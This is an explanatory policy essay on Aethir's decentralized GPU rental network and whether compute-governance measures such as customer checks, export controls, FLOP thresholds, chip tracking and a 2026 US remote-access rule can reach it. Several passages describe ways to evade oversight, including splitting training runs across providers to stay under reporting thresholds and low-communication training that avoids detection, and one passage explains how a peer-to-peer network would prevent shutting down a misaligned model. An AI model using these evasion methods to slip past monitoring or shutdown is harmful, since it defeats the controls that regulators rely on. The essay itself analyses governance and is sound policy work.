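# Aethir and decentralized GPU rental in debates over AI compute governance and export controls

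## What Aethir is and which controls on computing power are at issue

Aethir is a cloud computing network that rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models. The chips belong to independent owners in many countries, whom Aethir calls Cloud Hosts and pays in its own crypto token, ATH. The company began in 2022, according to *Mark Rydon*, CoinDesk's conference biography of its co-founder. Its customers are AI developers, game studios and blockchain firms. The crypto industry calls such businesses decentralized physical infrastructure networks, or "DePIN". A plainer name is "token-incentivized GPU network", meaning a marketplace for chips that many parties own, where payment is at least partly in a token.

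These networks matter to AI policy because several governments now regulate AI partly through the computing power needed to build it, an approach known as compute governance. The rules work best when someone knows who holds the chips and who is using them. That is harder to know when the chips are spread across hundreds of sites under many legal systems. Aethir's *Decentralized GPU Compute* (2026) markets this arrangement as a hedge against export controls. Researchers mostly discuss decentralized computing in general and seldom name Aethir, so their findings may not apply to the company.

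### One rental from start to finish

Aethir's two products are Atmosphere, which runs video games remotely, and Earth, which rents out whole physical servers for AI work. A small data center might want to offer a server of H100s, Nvidia's widely used AI chip, through Earth.

Aethir's *Step-by-Step Guide* (2025) tells the owner to set up a company or sole proprietorship, apply with a list of the hardware, and prove identity with an ID card or passport. Aethir's *Manage Your Wallet*, however, requires a host to connect a crypto wallet before adding machines but to pass the identity check only before withdrawing earnings, so a server could enter service before anyone had verified its owner.

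Next the owner runs a setup script that ties the server to the host's account, confirms the server's internet address and chip type, and waits up to 24 hours for Aethir to verify the machine. The owner then stakes ATH, locking up the tokens as a deposit, and the server goes into service. Under Aethir's *Operational Requirements for Cloud Hosts*, the network accepts no GPUs from China or from places under US or UN sanctions, and every server must allow remote login for management and monitoring. Aethir's *Manage GPUs* also bars machines behind a VPN, which can disguise a machine's location.

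Aethir's *FAQ* describes three kinds of component. Containers run the customer's application. Checkers test whether a Container matches its declared specification, both at registration and during use. Indexers match customers with Containers based on the fee, the quality of service and the Container's overall evaluation. The Checkers are also decentralized. People buy licences for them and, as Solana Compass explains, either run the software or delegate the job to someone else's machine. Under Aethir's *Slashing Mechanism*, a host whose hardware performs below its declared specification loses its entire original stake, with three days to appeal.

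According to Aethir's *Get Started*, a buyer fills in an application form with contact details and the reason for their interest, acquires ATH, and then rents. In the Earth portal, the buyer picks a chip, a region, a particular server and a rental period of at least one week, then pays Aethir. So for this product, the buyer can manually do much of the matching that Aethir's general description assigns to the Indexer. In *Aethir*, a review for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel criticize the form because it keeps the service from being truly self-service. The form has some value for a regulator, since it gives Aethir a chance to learn who the buyer is.

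During the rental, the customer installs and runs its own software for coordinating work across machines. Aethir continuously measures uptime, latency, throughput and error rates, and expects a host to respond to a reported fault within 15 minutes. These measurements show whether the server is working but reveal little about what the customer is computing on it. When the rental ends, the server goes back to its original state for the next client.

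Hosts earn service fees and token rewards. According to Aethir's *Rewards and Service Fees for Cloud Hosts*, the fees are priced in ordinary currency but paid in the ATH token, and the rewards, also in ATH, are called Proof of Capacity and Proof of Delivery. Roughly, Proof of Capacity pays hosts for keeping chips ready and Proof of Delivery pays them for work done. In an example Aethir gave in November 2025, an H100 rents for $1.25 an hour, with 80% going to the host and 20% to the "Aethir Foundation". At that price, one chip costs $210 for the minimum week of 168 hours, of which the host gets $168 before its own costs and the foundation gets $42. ATH dates from June 2024 and is capped at 42 billion units, Solana Compass reports; besides paying for compute, it gives holders a vote on governance decisions.

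Aethir thus does a good deal centrally. It admits the hosts, checks their identity, monitors the servers and takes a share of the fees. According to an older page, Aethir's *Service Fees*, the platform also sets uniform prices by region and specification. "Decentralized" is a fair description of who owns the chips but a much weaker one of who runs the market, and most of the controls discussed below depend more on who runs the market.

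### How large the network is

Aethir's *Strategic Compute Reserves* (December 2025) claimed more than 435,000 "GPU containers" in 93 countries. By 18 February 2026, Aethir put the figure at around 440,000 containers in 94 countries and over 200 locations. If each container were an H100, this would be one of the larger AI fleets in the world.

An Aethir container is a unit of service, and it can run on a gaming card or a data-center chip. Aethir's *The Container* defines it as a "virtual endpoint" that executes and renders an application, with a game as the leading example. Aethir's *What is the Checker Node* gives a single AI task and a virtual phone as other examples. Aethir blurs the distinction between containers and chips in its FAQ, which calls the same 435,000 containers "GPUs". A competitor's comparison, *io.net vs Aethir*, notes that containers may not correspond one-to-one with physical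 chips. io.net has an interest in saying so, but Aethir's own definition supports the point.

The numbers are far smaller for H100-class chips (data-center AI chips at or above the H100's level). The 2025 CoinDesk biography credits Aethir with more than 3,000 H100s. In its February 2026 statement, Aethir cites only "thousands" of H100s, later Nvidia models such as the H200 and B200, and other high-performance chips.

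Revenue provides a rough check on the number of H100s. At $1.25 an hour and the 95% utilization Aethir advertises, 440,000 H100s would bring in about $4.6 billion a year. Aethir (2026) reported $127.8 million for 2025. The network grew quickly, so a year-end count overstates the average, but even a tenth as many H100s would have earned some $460 million. The reported revenue equals the rent on about 12,300 H100s at that price and utilization, assuming none of it came from gaming customers. Several thousand H100-class chips seems the right order of magnitude. Nanos and colleagues, who rate the service "Underperforming", likewise judge that the decentralized concept suits cloud gaming but is not yet widely used for AI.

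### The companies behind the network

Predictive Oncology's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-3* (2025), a US securities filing, gives the clearest account of who built the network. It lists the developer as DCI Foundation, a foundation company registered in Panama. The developer may not be the operator, however, and in Aethir's payment example the 20% share goes to an "Aethir Foundation". Neither document establishes which legal person signs contracts with customers or keeps their records, and a regulator would need to know this first.

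Predictive Oncology, a Pittsburgh company listed on Nasdaq, used AI to help develop cancer drugs. In September 2025 it announced that it would also hold ATH as a treasury asset, and raised about $344 million to do so. Investors contributed about $51 million in cash and the rest in ATH, which had a notional value of $293 million and a discounted value of $173 million. DCI Foundation agreed to add 20% to whatever ATH the company bought on the open market. By 19 November 2025 Predictive Oncology held 5.6 billion tokens, worth about $107 million at 1.9 cents each.

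The company now trades as Axe Compute, under the ticker AGPU, and its main business is selling GPU capacity. For the first quarter of 2026, Axe Compute (2026) reported 2.83 billion ATH worth $20.2 million, or about 0.7 cents each, and rights to more tokens from DCI Foundation through December 2028. Its compute business earned $7,000 that quarter. In April it signed a $260 million contract for 2,304 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and by its third-quarter report of 17 November 2026 it had more than $3 billion of signed build contracts, according to Stock Analysis' *Axe Compute Inc. (AGPU)*.

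It is unclear how much of this runs on Aethir. Aethir's *Axe Compute’s AI Infrastructure Play* calls the network the "powering force" behind Axe Compute's deployments. Yet the April contract is for one cluster in one American data center, and Quartr's *Axe Compute (AGPU) Registration filing summary* (2026) describes a company that sources capacity from hardware manufacturers and holds ATH as a reserve for getting compute quickly. That part of the business resembles an ordinary cloud provider. Axe Compute also gives the Aethir ecosystem a member with a US address, named officers and a duty to file accounts, the sort of party regulators are used to dealing with.

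### Why regulators look to computing power

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of the three to govern, for four reasons. Large amounts of it are detectable because they use so much electricity; 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a physical chip, while anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. It is quantifiable because chips have known speeds and officials can count them. Finally, few firms produce the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the most advanced production requires.

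These properties belong to chips in bulk and to the supply chain that produces them. They apply less to a chip that is already installed and rented to strangers. Each of the four controls below therefore needs a person or company it can be applied to, at a different point in the chip's life.

**Know-your-customer (KYC) rules** would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and keep records of them, much as banks do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed such a rule for American providers in January 2024. The checks would happen when a customer opens an account, and the rule only works if the law can identify the provider. An ordinary cloud company is the only candidate for that role, but in Aethir's case the provider could be the foundation, the host that owns the server, or a reseller such as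 Axe Compute.

**Export controls** require a licence to ship certain goods to certain places. For AI chips, the main US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The main threshold for China is 4,800. This control applies to the exporter at shipment and to the buyer, who declares where the chip will go. Remote access, which means using a chip over a network without possessing it, raises a separate legal question that a US rule of November 2026 partly addresses.

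**Compute thresholds** attach legal duties to models or hardware above a certain size. They are usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed during training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 800 years to perform that many operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

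President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered hardware, but only clusters in a single data center with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. That clause would not have covered any number of chips scattered among many hosts. Thresholds on models apply wherever the chips are, but they rely on developers to report themselves. A cloud provider that sees the whole job can serve as a check on a developer that doesn't report. But a host that rents out one server would see only its own part of a training run if low-communication training, in which separated groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, let a developer spread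 the run over many hosts.

**Chip tracking** includes both a register of who holds advanced chips and technical means of verifying where the chips are. In one design for verifying location, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A register depends on owners reporting each sale or move, while location checks require the manufacturer to build in the function and the owner to keep the chip reachable. Aethir already tells hosts to inventory the model, serial number and location of every GPU. This is much of what a register would hold, but a list that the owner compiles is weak evidence of where a chip is.

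## Three views of what distributed GPU rental does to oversight

Writers on decentralized computing disagree about whether it weakens controls like these, and about whether weaker controls would be bad. Several governance researchers think it reduces oversight. Aethir's co-founder says the company vets the people it deals with. Some founders of rival networks, and at least one scholar of internet governance, object to central control itself.

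### Scattered chips weaken oversight

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes the risks of these training methods in detail but does not assess Aethir. It distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many parties contribute chips and no central organization is in charge. Aethir has features of both. Its chips have many owners, but a customer who rented servers from twenty hosts for one training run would coordinate that run alone, which is closer to distributed training under the paper's definitions.

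Kryś and colleagues raise the concern, among others, that powerful models, some with dangerous capabilities, will spread to more people. Groups that cannot train a leading model now depend on companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If those companies stopped publishing, pooling chips would give these groups another way to get powerful models. Scattered chips are particularly well suited to post-training, which strengthens an existing model's abilities, because it can work with limited communication between chips. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall. They ask governments to consider the marginal risk, which is the danger decentralization adds to what already exists. For Aethir this may be small. A group that wants to post-train a published model can already rent a few servers from an ordinary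 cloud company, so Aethir adds to the risk mainly if it accepts customers whom other providers would turn away.

Some researchers also want governments to be able to shut down a model that is misaligned or being misused. Even when anyone can download a model, running it at scale takes specialized chips that mostly sit in large data centers, where authorities can find them. A true peer-to-peer network would remove the option of shutting a model down. New machines would join without anyone's approval, other machines would check their work cryptographically, and the network would reorganize itself whenever a machine dropped out. Kryś and colleagues found no training system that had fully reached this stage by July 2025, though some developers are aiming for it. Aethir is far from this stage because it runs its market centrally. A government could order it to stop serving someone, after working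 out which of the companies and foundations behind the network to address.

Fragmented visibility is the concern that applies most directly to rental. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one training run into smaller parallel jobs at different cloud providers, so that no provider sees a job large enough to report. Reaching the EU threshold takes roughly 800 years of H100 time, which would cost about $8.8 million at Aethir's example price. A single provider would surely notice a customer spending that much, but if the developer split the work evenly among ten providers, each would see a bill of under $900,000.

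Regulators might still detect the split by comparing how much data the groups of chips exchange and with which internet addresses, but the providers would have to share that information. Low-communication training makes the split harder to detect. When the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could lengthen the interval. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

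Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. Cloud providers' ordinary business records already contain much of what a regulator would want, including chip type, hours used, power draw and network traffic. Researchers have used this kind of data to build classifiers that identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But each provider's records cover only that provider, and the classifiers become less accurate when a customer splits a training run across several providers. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Identity checks are also done separately by each provider, so a customer refused by one can try another.

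How far this applies to Aethir depends on who counts as the provider. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a worldwide system able to pause AI development, would place the duty to check customers on large providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Aethir as a whole somewhat resembles these companies because it handles the rentals for all its sites, but a single host does not. Ansari describes a scheme in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Aethir could probably run such a count, because customers pay it. A host with one eight-chip server could not usefully do so, because one customer would have to occupy the server for ten years to trigger a warning set at a tenth of the EU threshold.

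Critics can quote Aethir's own marketing. In February 2026, Aethir wrote that having hosts worldwide lets it "circumvent GPU export controls", and it advertised "no dependency on a single country or regulator". It also listed "regulatory chokepoints" among the drawbacks of large centralized clouds, although those chokepoints are where regulators can apply their rules. According to CoinDesk's interview with Aethir's co-founder, *Aethir’s Mark Rydon*, The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that Chinese firms were getting around US controls by renting decentralized computing power abroad from companies similar to Aethir.

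Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls on chips to stay relevant. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but a large run still needs a great many of them. The biggest cloud companies can adopt any method that works, and they can better afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments consider extending the controls to memory performance and to the equipment that connects chips inside a server. They worry mostly about how to see who uses the chips after the sale.

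### The marketplace can be governed

In an interview given to CoinDesk in late 2024 and published in January 2025, Rydon said that Aethir does not accept high-performance computing requests "from places like China" and that it geofences, or blocks access by location. CoinDesk also described identity checks on participants. Aethir is therefore not fully "permissionless", the crypto industry's word for a system anyone can join without approval.

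Rydon's reasons were commercial. Large customers want an agreement that defines performance and reliability, and he called this layer of the business necessary for "$100 million deals". He doubted that anyone knows how to build a truly permissionless hardware network, because a business cannot rely on hosts who come and go without penalty. This argument is stronger than a promise of good behavior, because a buyer spending that much needs someone to sue if the servers fail, and a regulator can demand records from the same party.

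*Beyond Training*, a 2026 taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, offers some support from outside the industry. It argues that regulators can treat a marketplace as a chokepoint and leave the platform to enforce conditions on everyone who trades there. Its examples include Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which give customers access to models from many companies. Such a platform meters every request, manages each customer's identity, sets quotas, filters content and can cut off any customer, because it owns the systems that the models run on.

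Aethir does not own most of the servers it rents out, so it has only some of these powers. It knows who rents which server and can refuse an applicant, but it cannot easily filter what customers do with software they install themselves. It could probably use its remote access to cut a customer off, but the server is in the host's building, and nothing physical prevents the host from then serving the same customer privately.

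The commercial incentive is also weaker for small customers. At Aethir's example price, a server with eight H100s costs $1,680 for the minimum week. That sum is too small to justify negotiating a detailed service agreement, so the application form is the main check. Even in a large deal, a contract about uptime gives Aethir little reason to ask who ultimately owns the customer.

CoinDesk added the word "requests", in brackets, to Rydon's statement about China. Rydon then said that H100s are "not meant to be in China" and that Aethir does not allow "that compute to onboard". A host onboards a machine by adding it to the network. Rydon may therefore have meant that Aethir refuses chips located in China, which matches its published rules for hosts. If so, Rydon may have said less about Chinese customers, the subject of the Wall Street Journal's report, than CoinDesk's article suggests.

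A geofence is a weak check on customers because they can hide their location with a VPN, and a Chinese company can order through an office in another country. Ordinary cloud companies face the same problem. In December 2026, Bitdeer AI Cloud, which runs its own GPU service, blocked internet addresses in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and tightened identity checks for all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026). The identity checks are more likely than the address blocking to catch a customer who uses a foreign address.

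Rydon's account is largely consistent with the February 2026 post. In the post, Aethir also says that it remains "compliant with local regulations" and that it gets around export controls by serving each client from the nearest available chips. A startup that cannot easily import Nvidia's H200s, for example, could rent some that another company has lawfully installed in a neighboring country, and no chip would cross a border. If Aethir did this for most of the world while refusing customers in China, both statements would be true, and "circumvent" would be a provocative word for a legal workaround.

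In the same post, Aethir promises clients "guaranteed access" to high-performance chips regardless of location and calls its infrastructure "immune to geopolitical risks". But it cannot guarantee access to customers it turns away, and because it adjusts its business to US policy on China, it is exposed to changes in that policy. The post mentions neither China nor identity checks. Its promise to comply with local rules is also narrower than it may sound, because US export rules can still apply to a chip in another country.

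The post was an advertisement to buyers worried about supply, while Rydon was answering a journalist who had brought up China. Neither source gives the number of customers Aethir has refused or describes what happens when a company with a Chinese parent applies. Rydon's interview is reasonable evidence that Aethir can act as a gatekeeper, but much weaker evidence of how strictly it does so.

### Central control is the danger, or cannot work

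Some writers fear the very concentration that makes computing power easy to govern. David and Daniil Liberman, entrepreneurs and former directors of product at Snap, make this case in *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI* (Fortune, 2026). They put Nvidia's share of the data-center GPU market at 85% and three American companies' share of global cloud capacity at about 63%. By their figures, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing power and China around 15%. They regard US export controls as proof that this concentration already lets a government decide which countries can develop certain kinds of AI. Those affected include businesses that lose a service overnight because of sanctions or a provider's new terms.

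Their remedy is an open network to which anyone can contribute chips. It would give customers an alternative to the big clouds, which would limit what those clouds could charge or forbid even if the network did not outperform them.

The Libermans have an interest in this conclusion because they created Gonka, a decentralized computing network. Aethir has a similar interest when it advertises "compute sovereignty". Their interests don't make the concern about concentration wrong, and some people without a commercial stake partly share it. Kryś and colleagues list protection against concentrated power among the possible benefits of decentralized AI, along with training on private data that never leaves its owner. Even Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance can harm privacy and centralize power, and they propose guardrails.

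The remedy is less convincing than the complaint. The hosts in these networks still mostly need chips from Nvidia or a few competitors, so spreading out ownership does little to reduce Washington's control over the supply. The Libermans built Gonka for inference, or running already-trained models. That may help a business whose provider cuts it off, but would not do much for a country that wants to train its own model. Aethir is also a gatekeeper, though a far smaller one than Amazon.

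Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech who is not selling such a network, has a more fundamental objection. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that "AI" is a loose label for applications of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. If that is right, nobody can clearly separate AI from the rest of that system and govern it alone. Governing it would mean controlling chips, cloud companies, data and software together, and no state has authority over the whole system. Mueller concludes that many proposals are either unworkable or require an extraordinary centralization of power. His argument is about computing in general, and he does not discuss GPU rental.

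In June 2026 Mueller applied the argument to a global pause in AI development, after the AI company Anthropic called for the world to have that option. A pause would need the cooperation of every government and every firm in the computer industry, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). Rival states do not trust each other enough to stop, or to let foreigners inspect their hardware, and each would gain by cheating. Even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, other countries could not force it to comply. An effective pause would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide. Mueller also points to the US government's decision in the 1970s to classify encryption as a weapon, which began decades of attempts to keep strong encryption out of civilian hands. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), likewise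 thinks decentralized computing would be far harder to track than nuclear facilities.

This is a strong case against a global pause, but it applies less to the controls that concern Aethir. A rule requiring Aethir to check its customers would not need Russia's or China's consent. Some customers would evade it, but it could still make evasion slower and more expensive. Ansari takes a similar view of controls built into chips, arguing that they should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, and need not make it impossible.

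Compute thresholds partly answer the objection about where AI begins and ends. A regulator can notice a run of 10^25 operations without defining AI, and nearly all other computing falls far below that line. But this works only while the most capable models need enormous computing power in places a regulator can watch. If developers could do the same work on thousands of small, scattered groups of chips, a regulator would have to monitor many more machines and people, and Mueller's warning about surveillance would become much more realistic.

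Mueller's criticism of export controls is harder to dismiss. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that each new restriction strengthens China's commitment to making its own chips, which undermines the aim of keeping China behind. On Ansari's timetable, the most ambitious controls inside chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which is about as long as chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for them to work. This is awkward for supporters of compute governance because, if Mueller is right about China, export controls are shortening that period.

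### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power a government should have over computing. Much of the rest depends on two questions of fact.

One question is whether the law reaches the hosts and the customers. Rydon's assurances and Aethir's post predate the US rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A small host may or may not count as such a data center, and someone would have to identify the customer's ultimate parent.

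The other question is whether chips scattered among many hosts can handle important training runs. If they cannot, a developer gains little by splitting a large run among them, and gaps in the oversight of a network like Aethir's do limited harm. If they can, regulators must either miss some of these runs or monitor a much larger share of the world's computers.

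## Whether customer checks and US export rules reach a network of independent hosts

Until November 2026, a data center outside China could generally rent H100s to a Chinese company without a US licence, although shipping the same chips to China required one. This difference dates from an advisory opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009). A company had asked how the export regulations applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, in which a customer's applications run on a "group of loosely coupled, sometimes heterogeneous and geographically dispersed computers". BIS decided that providing either kind of computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. BIS (2014) restated this in a reply about software that customers use online without downloading.

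*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains the reasoning behind BIS's 2009 opinion. BIS treated an export as sending hardware or code abroad, and someone who only uses a machine remotely receives neither. The opinion's description of grid computing fits Aethir's network fairly well, though not exactly. The 2009 question concerned customers who stored data or ran predetermined programs, while a customer of Aethir's Earth service gets a whole server and can install any software. It also mattered much less who rented a server in 2009, 13 years before the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022.

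In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) advised BIS against a general ban on renting controlled chips to China. They argued that governments can control rented chips more precisely than sold ones. After a sale, the exporting country has little say over who uses a chip or for what, whereas a cloud provider can see from its billing records how much computing power each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time. A general ban would give up this control, and they expected it to push Chinese companies toward domestic chips and toward clouds in less regulated countries.

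Heim and Egan proposed identity checks for customers using enough compute to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Providers would turn away customers on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need special licences. About every six months, providers would also report how much computing power customers in each region were buying. To catch customers who split their work across providers, they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

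All this assumes that the provider both knows the customer and controls the machine. Aethir has the billing records but the host has the machine, which complicates nearly every rule discussed below.

### The customer-check proposal and the bill in Congress

The KYC rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to do more than check names. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, according to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025). The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, phone number, and email and internet addresses. The draft drew on two executive orders, one from President Trump's first term and President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect reports on training runs.

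The proposal would have been hard to apply to Aethir because it covered American providers. The foundation that developed the network is registered in Panama, and although a host in Texas might count as an American provider, it would not necessarily know who was renting its server. Biden's order also called for rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers. Those rules might have covered Aethir when it rented out servers belonging to American hosts, but not when it rented out a server in Japan.

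One part of the export rules still requires customer checks. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China certain chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, and it made checks against unauthorized remote access a condition of the licence. That condition applies only to those sales, not to cloud providers generally.

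Congress has considered a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote use of controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the banking committee, according to the bill tracker The Lobby. Another tracker, PolicySoup, still listed it there in June.

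### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop anyone from circumventing existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. Nine months earlier, Aethir had advertised its worldwide hosts as a way to "circumvent GPU export controls".

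The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers transfers of the chip itself and still does not treat renting one out as an export. Suppose a distributor wants to sell H100 servers to a data center in Japan that rents to a Chinese AI developer. Shipping the servers from the United States is an export, shipping them from a third country is a reexport, and passing them from one Japanese company to another is an in-country transfer. Each can require a licence, even if no American company takes part. Morrison Foerster explains that a US-origin chip still falls under the rule when it is put inside a foreign-made server.

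The distributor needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the servers will go into a data center providing a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, so a distributor that never asked would have a poor defense.

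The customers in question are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses what an online shop shows visitors.

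A later change of use can also require a licence. If the Japanese data center had only Japanese customers when it bought the servers and then began providing that much computing power to the Chinese developer, the center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer would need the licence. This part of the rule matters most for Aethir, because its hosts often own their chips before they join and may have a different customer every week.

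Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster regards some of BIS's claims about the legality of these past arrangements as contestable. BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations.

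A separate part of the rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. An independent host in Singapore that wants to add H100s to Aethir's network may therefore need its supplier to get a licence, even if all its customers are European, while an American-owned competitor there may not need one.

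Ownership matters for hosts in other countries too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that supplying advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company has required a licence since November 2023, wherever that company is. Aethir's published rule for hosts excludes GPUs from China and sanctioned places, but it covers only where the chips come from. Aethir would have to check a host's ownership separately to know whether the host had acquired its chips lawfully.

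### Whether separate hosts add up

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. This is consistent with the law firm Perkins Coie's estimate that a quota of 790,000,000 TPP under an earlier US rule was equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. The new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips customers can use, not how long they use them. Renting 760 H100s for a week, Aethir's minimum, would cost about $160,000 at its example price. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 that Heim and Egan proposed. BIS has therefore set its threshold far below the level at which a customer could quickly train a leading model. It has also restricted customers by country, which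 Heim and Egan advised against in 2023, though they wanted the government to be ready to tighten the rules if models became more dangerous.

The 3,000 H100s that CoinDesk credited to Aethir in 2025 come to about 47 million TPP, or four times the threshold, but only the chips serving customers from the listed countries would count. If a quarter of them served Chinese companies, the network as a whole would be at about the threshold. Most individual hosts would probably be below it, since an eight-chip server has only about 1% of the threshold TPP.

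The result therefore depends on whether BIS adds the hosts together. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that pool resources, spread work among themselves and copy data so that they operate as a "unified whole". The sites can be connected digitally. This definition seems to be modeled on a large cloud company that moves its customers' work among several of its own buildings.

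BIS could plausibly regard Aethir's hosts as linked. They offer their chips through one marketplace, which collects customers' payments, monitors every server and, according to Aethir's general description, matches customers to machines. To a customer, this looks much like one provider with many sites.

There is also a reasonable case that the hosts are not linked. A customer of Earth picks a particular server, and its host has no evident role in running anyone else's. Aethir's descriptions of the service don't suggest that one host's server copies data from another's. Sharing a sales channel may not make two businesses a "unified whole", just as two hotels that list rooms on the same website remain separate businesses.

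A customer could install software that makes servers from twenty hosts work on one job. The servers would then share work and data, but the customer would have linked them, perhaps without the hosts knowing. It is unclear whether the definition covers such links. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster says companies should comment on the threshold and the method for adding up sites.

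Even if BIS decided that the hosts were linked, it would still have to determine who needed the licence. Each server belongs to its host, who may know nothing about the customer's parent company or what the customer rents elsewhere. Aethir is better placed to know both, but it doesn't own most of the chips. It might count as an operator, since it admits the machines, requires remote access to them and deals with the customers. In that case, one licence duty could cover the whole network. Otherwise, BIS would have to deal with many small owners who could each truthfully say they didn't know about the customer's parent company or other rentals.

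The rule is easier to apply to Axe Compute, the listed company that holds Aethir's token. Its April contract was for 2,304 B300 chips in one data center. Even if a B300 were rated no higher than an H100, that site alone would be at three times the threshold. But the data center is in the United States, and exports, reexports and in-country transfers all concern chips that go abroad or are already there. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary but to data centers "wherever located" in its fuller description. If chips that never leave the country fall outside the rule, Congress would need to pass something like the Remote Access Security Act to cover them.

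BIS has some power over foreign hosts who ignore it. It can add them to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter chip controls. Losing access to new Nvidia chips would be a serious penalty for a data center that needs to replace its hardware every few years, but less so for someone who owns one server and doesn't plan to buy another.

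### Who would do the work

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and co-authors, describes four roles a cloud provider can play in regulating AI. The provider can protect models and equipment (securer), store information that regulators may need (record keeper), check customers and their activities (verifier), and act against customers who break the rules (enforcer). Amazon or Microsoft could fill all four roles, but at Aethir they are split among different parties, and some may not be filled at all.

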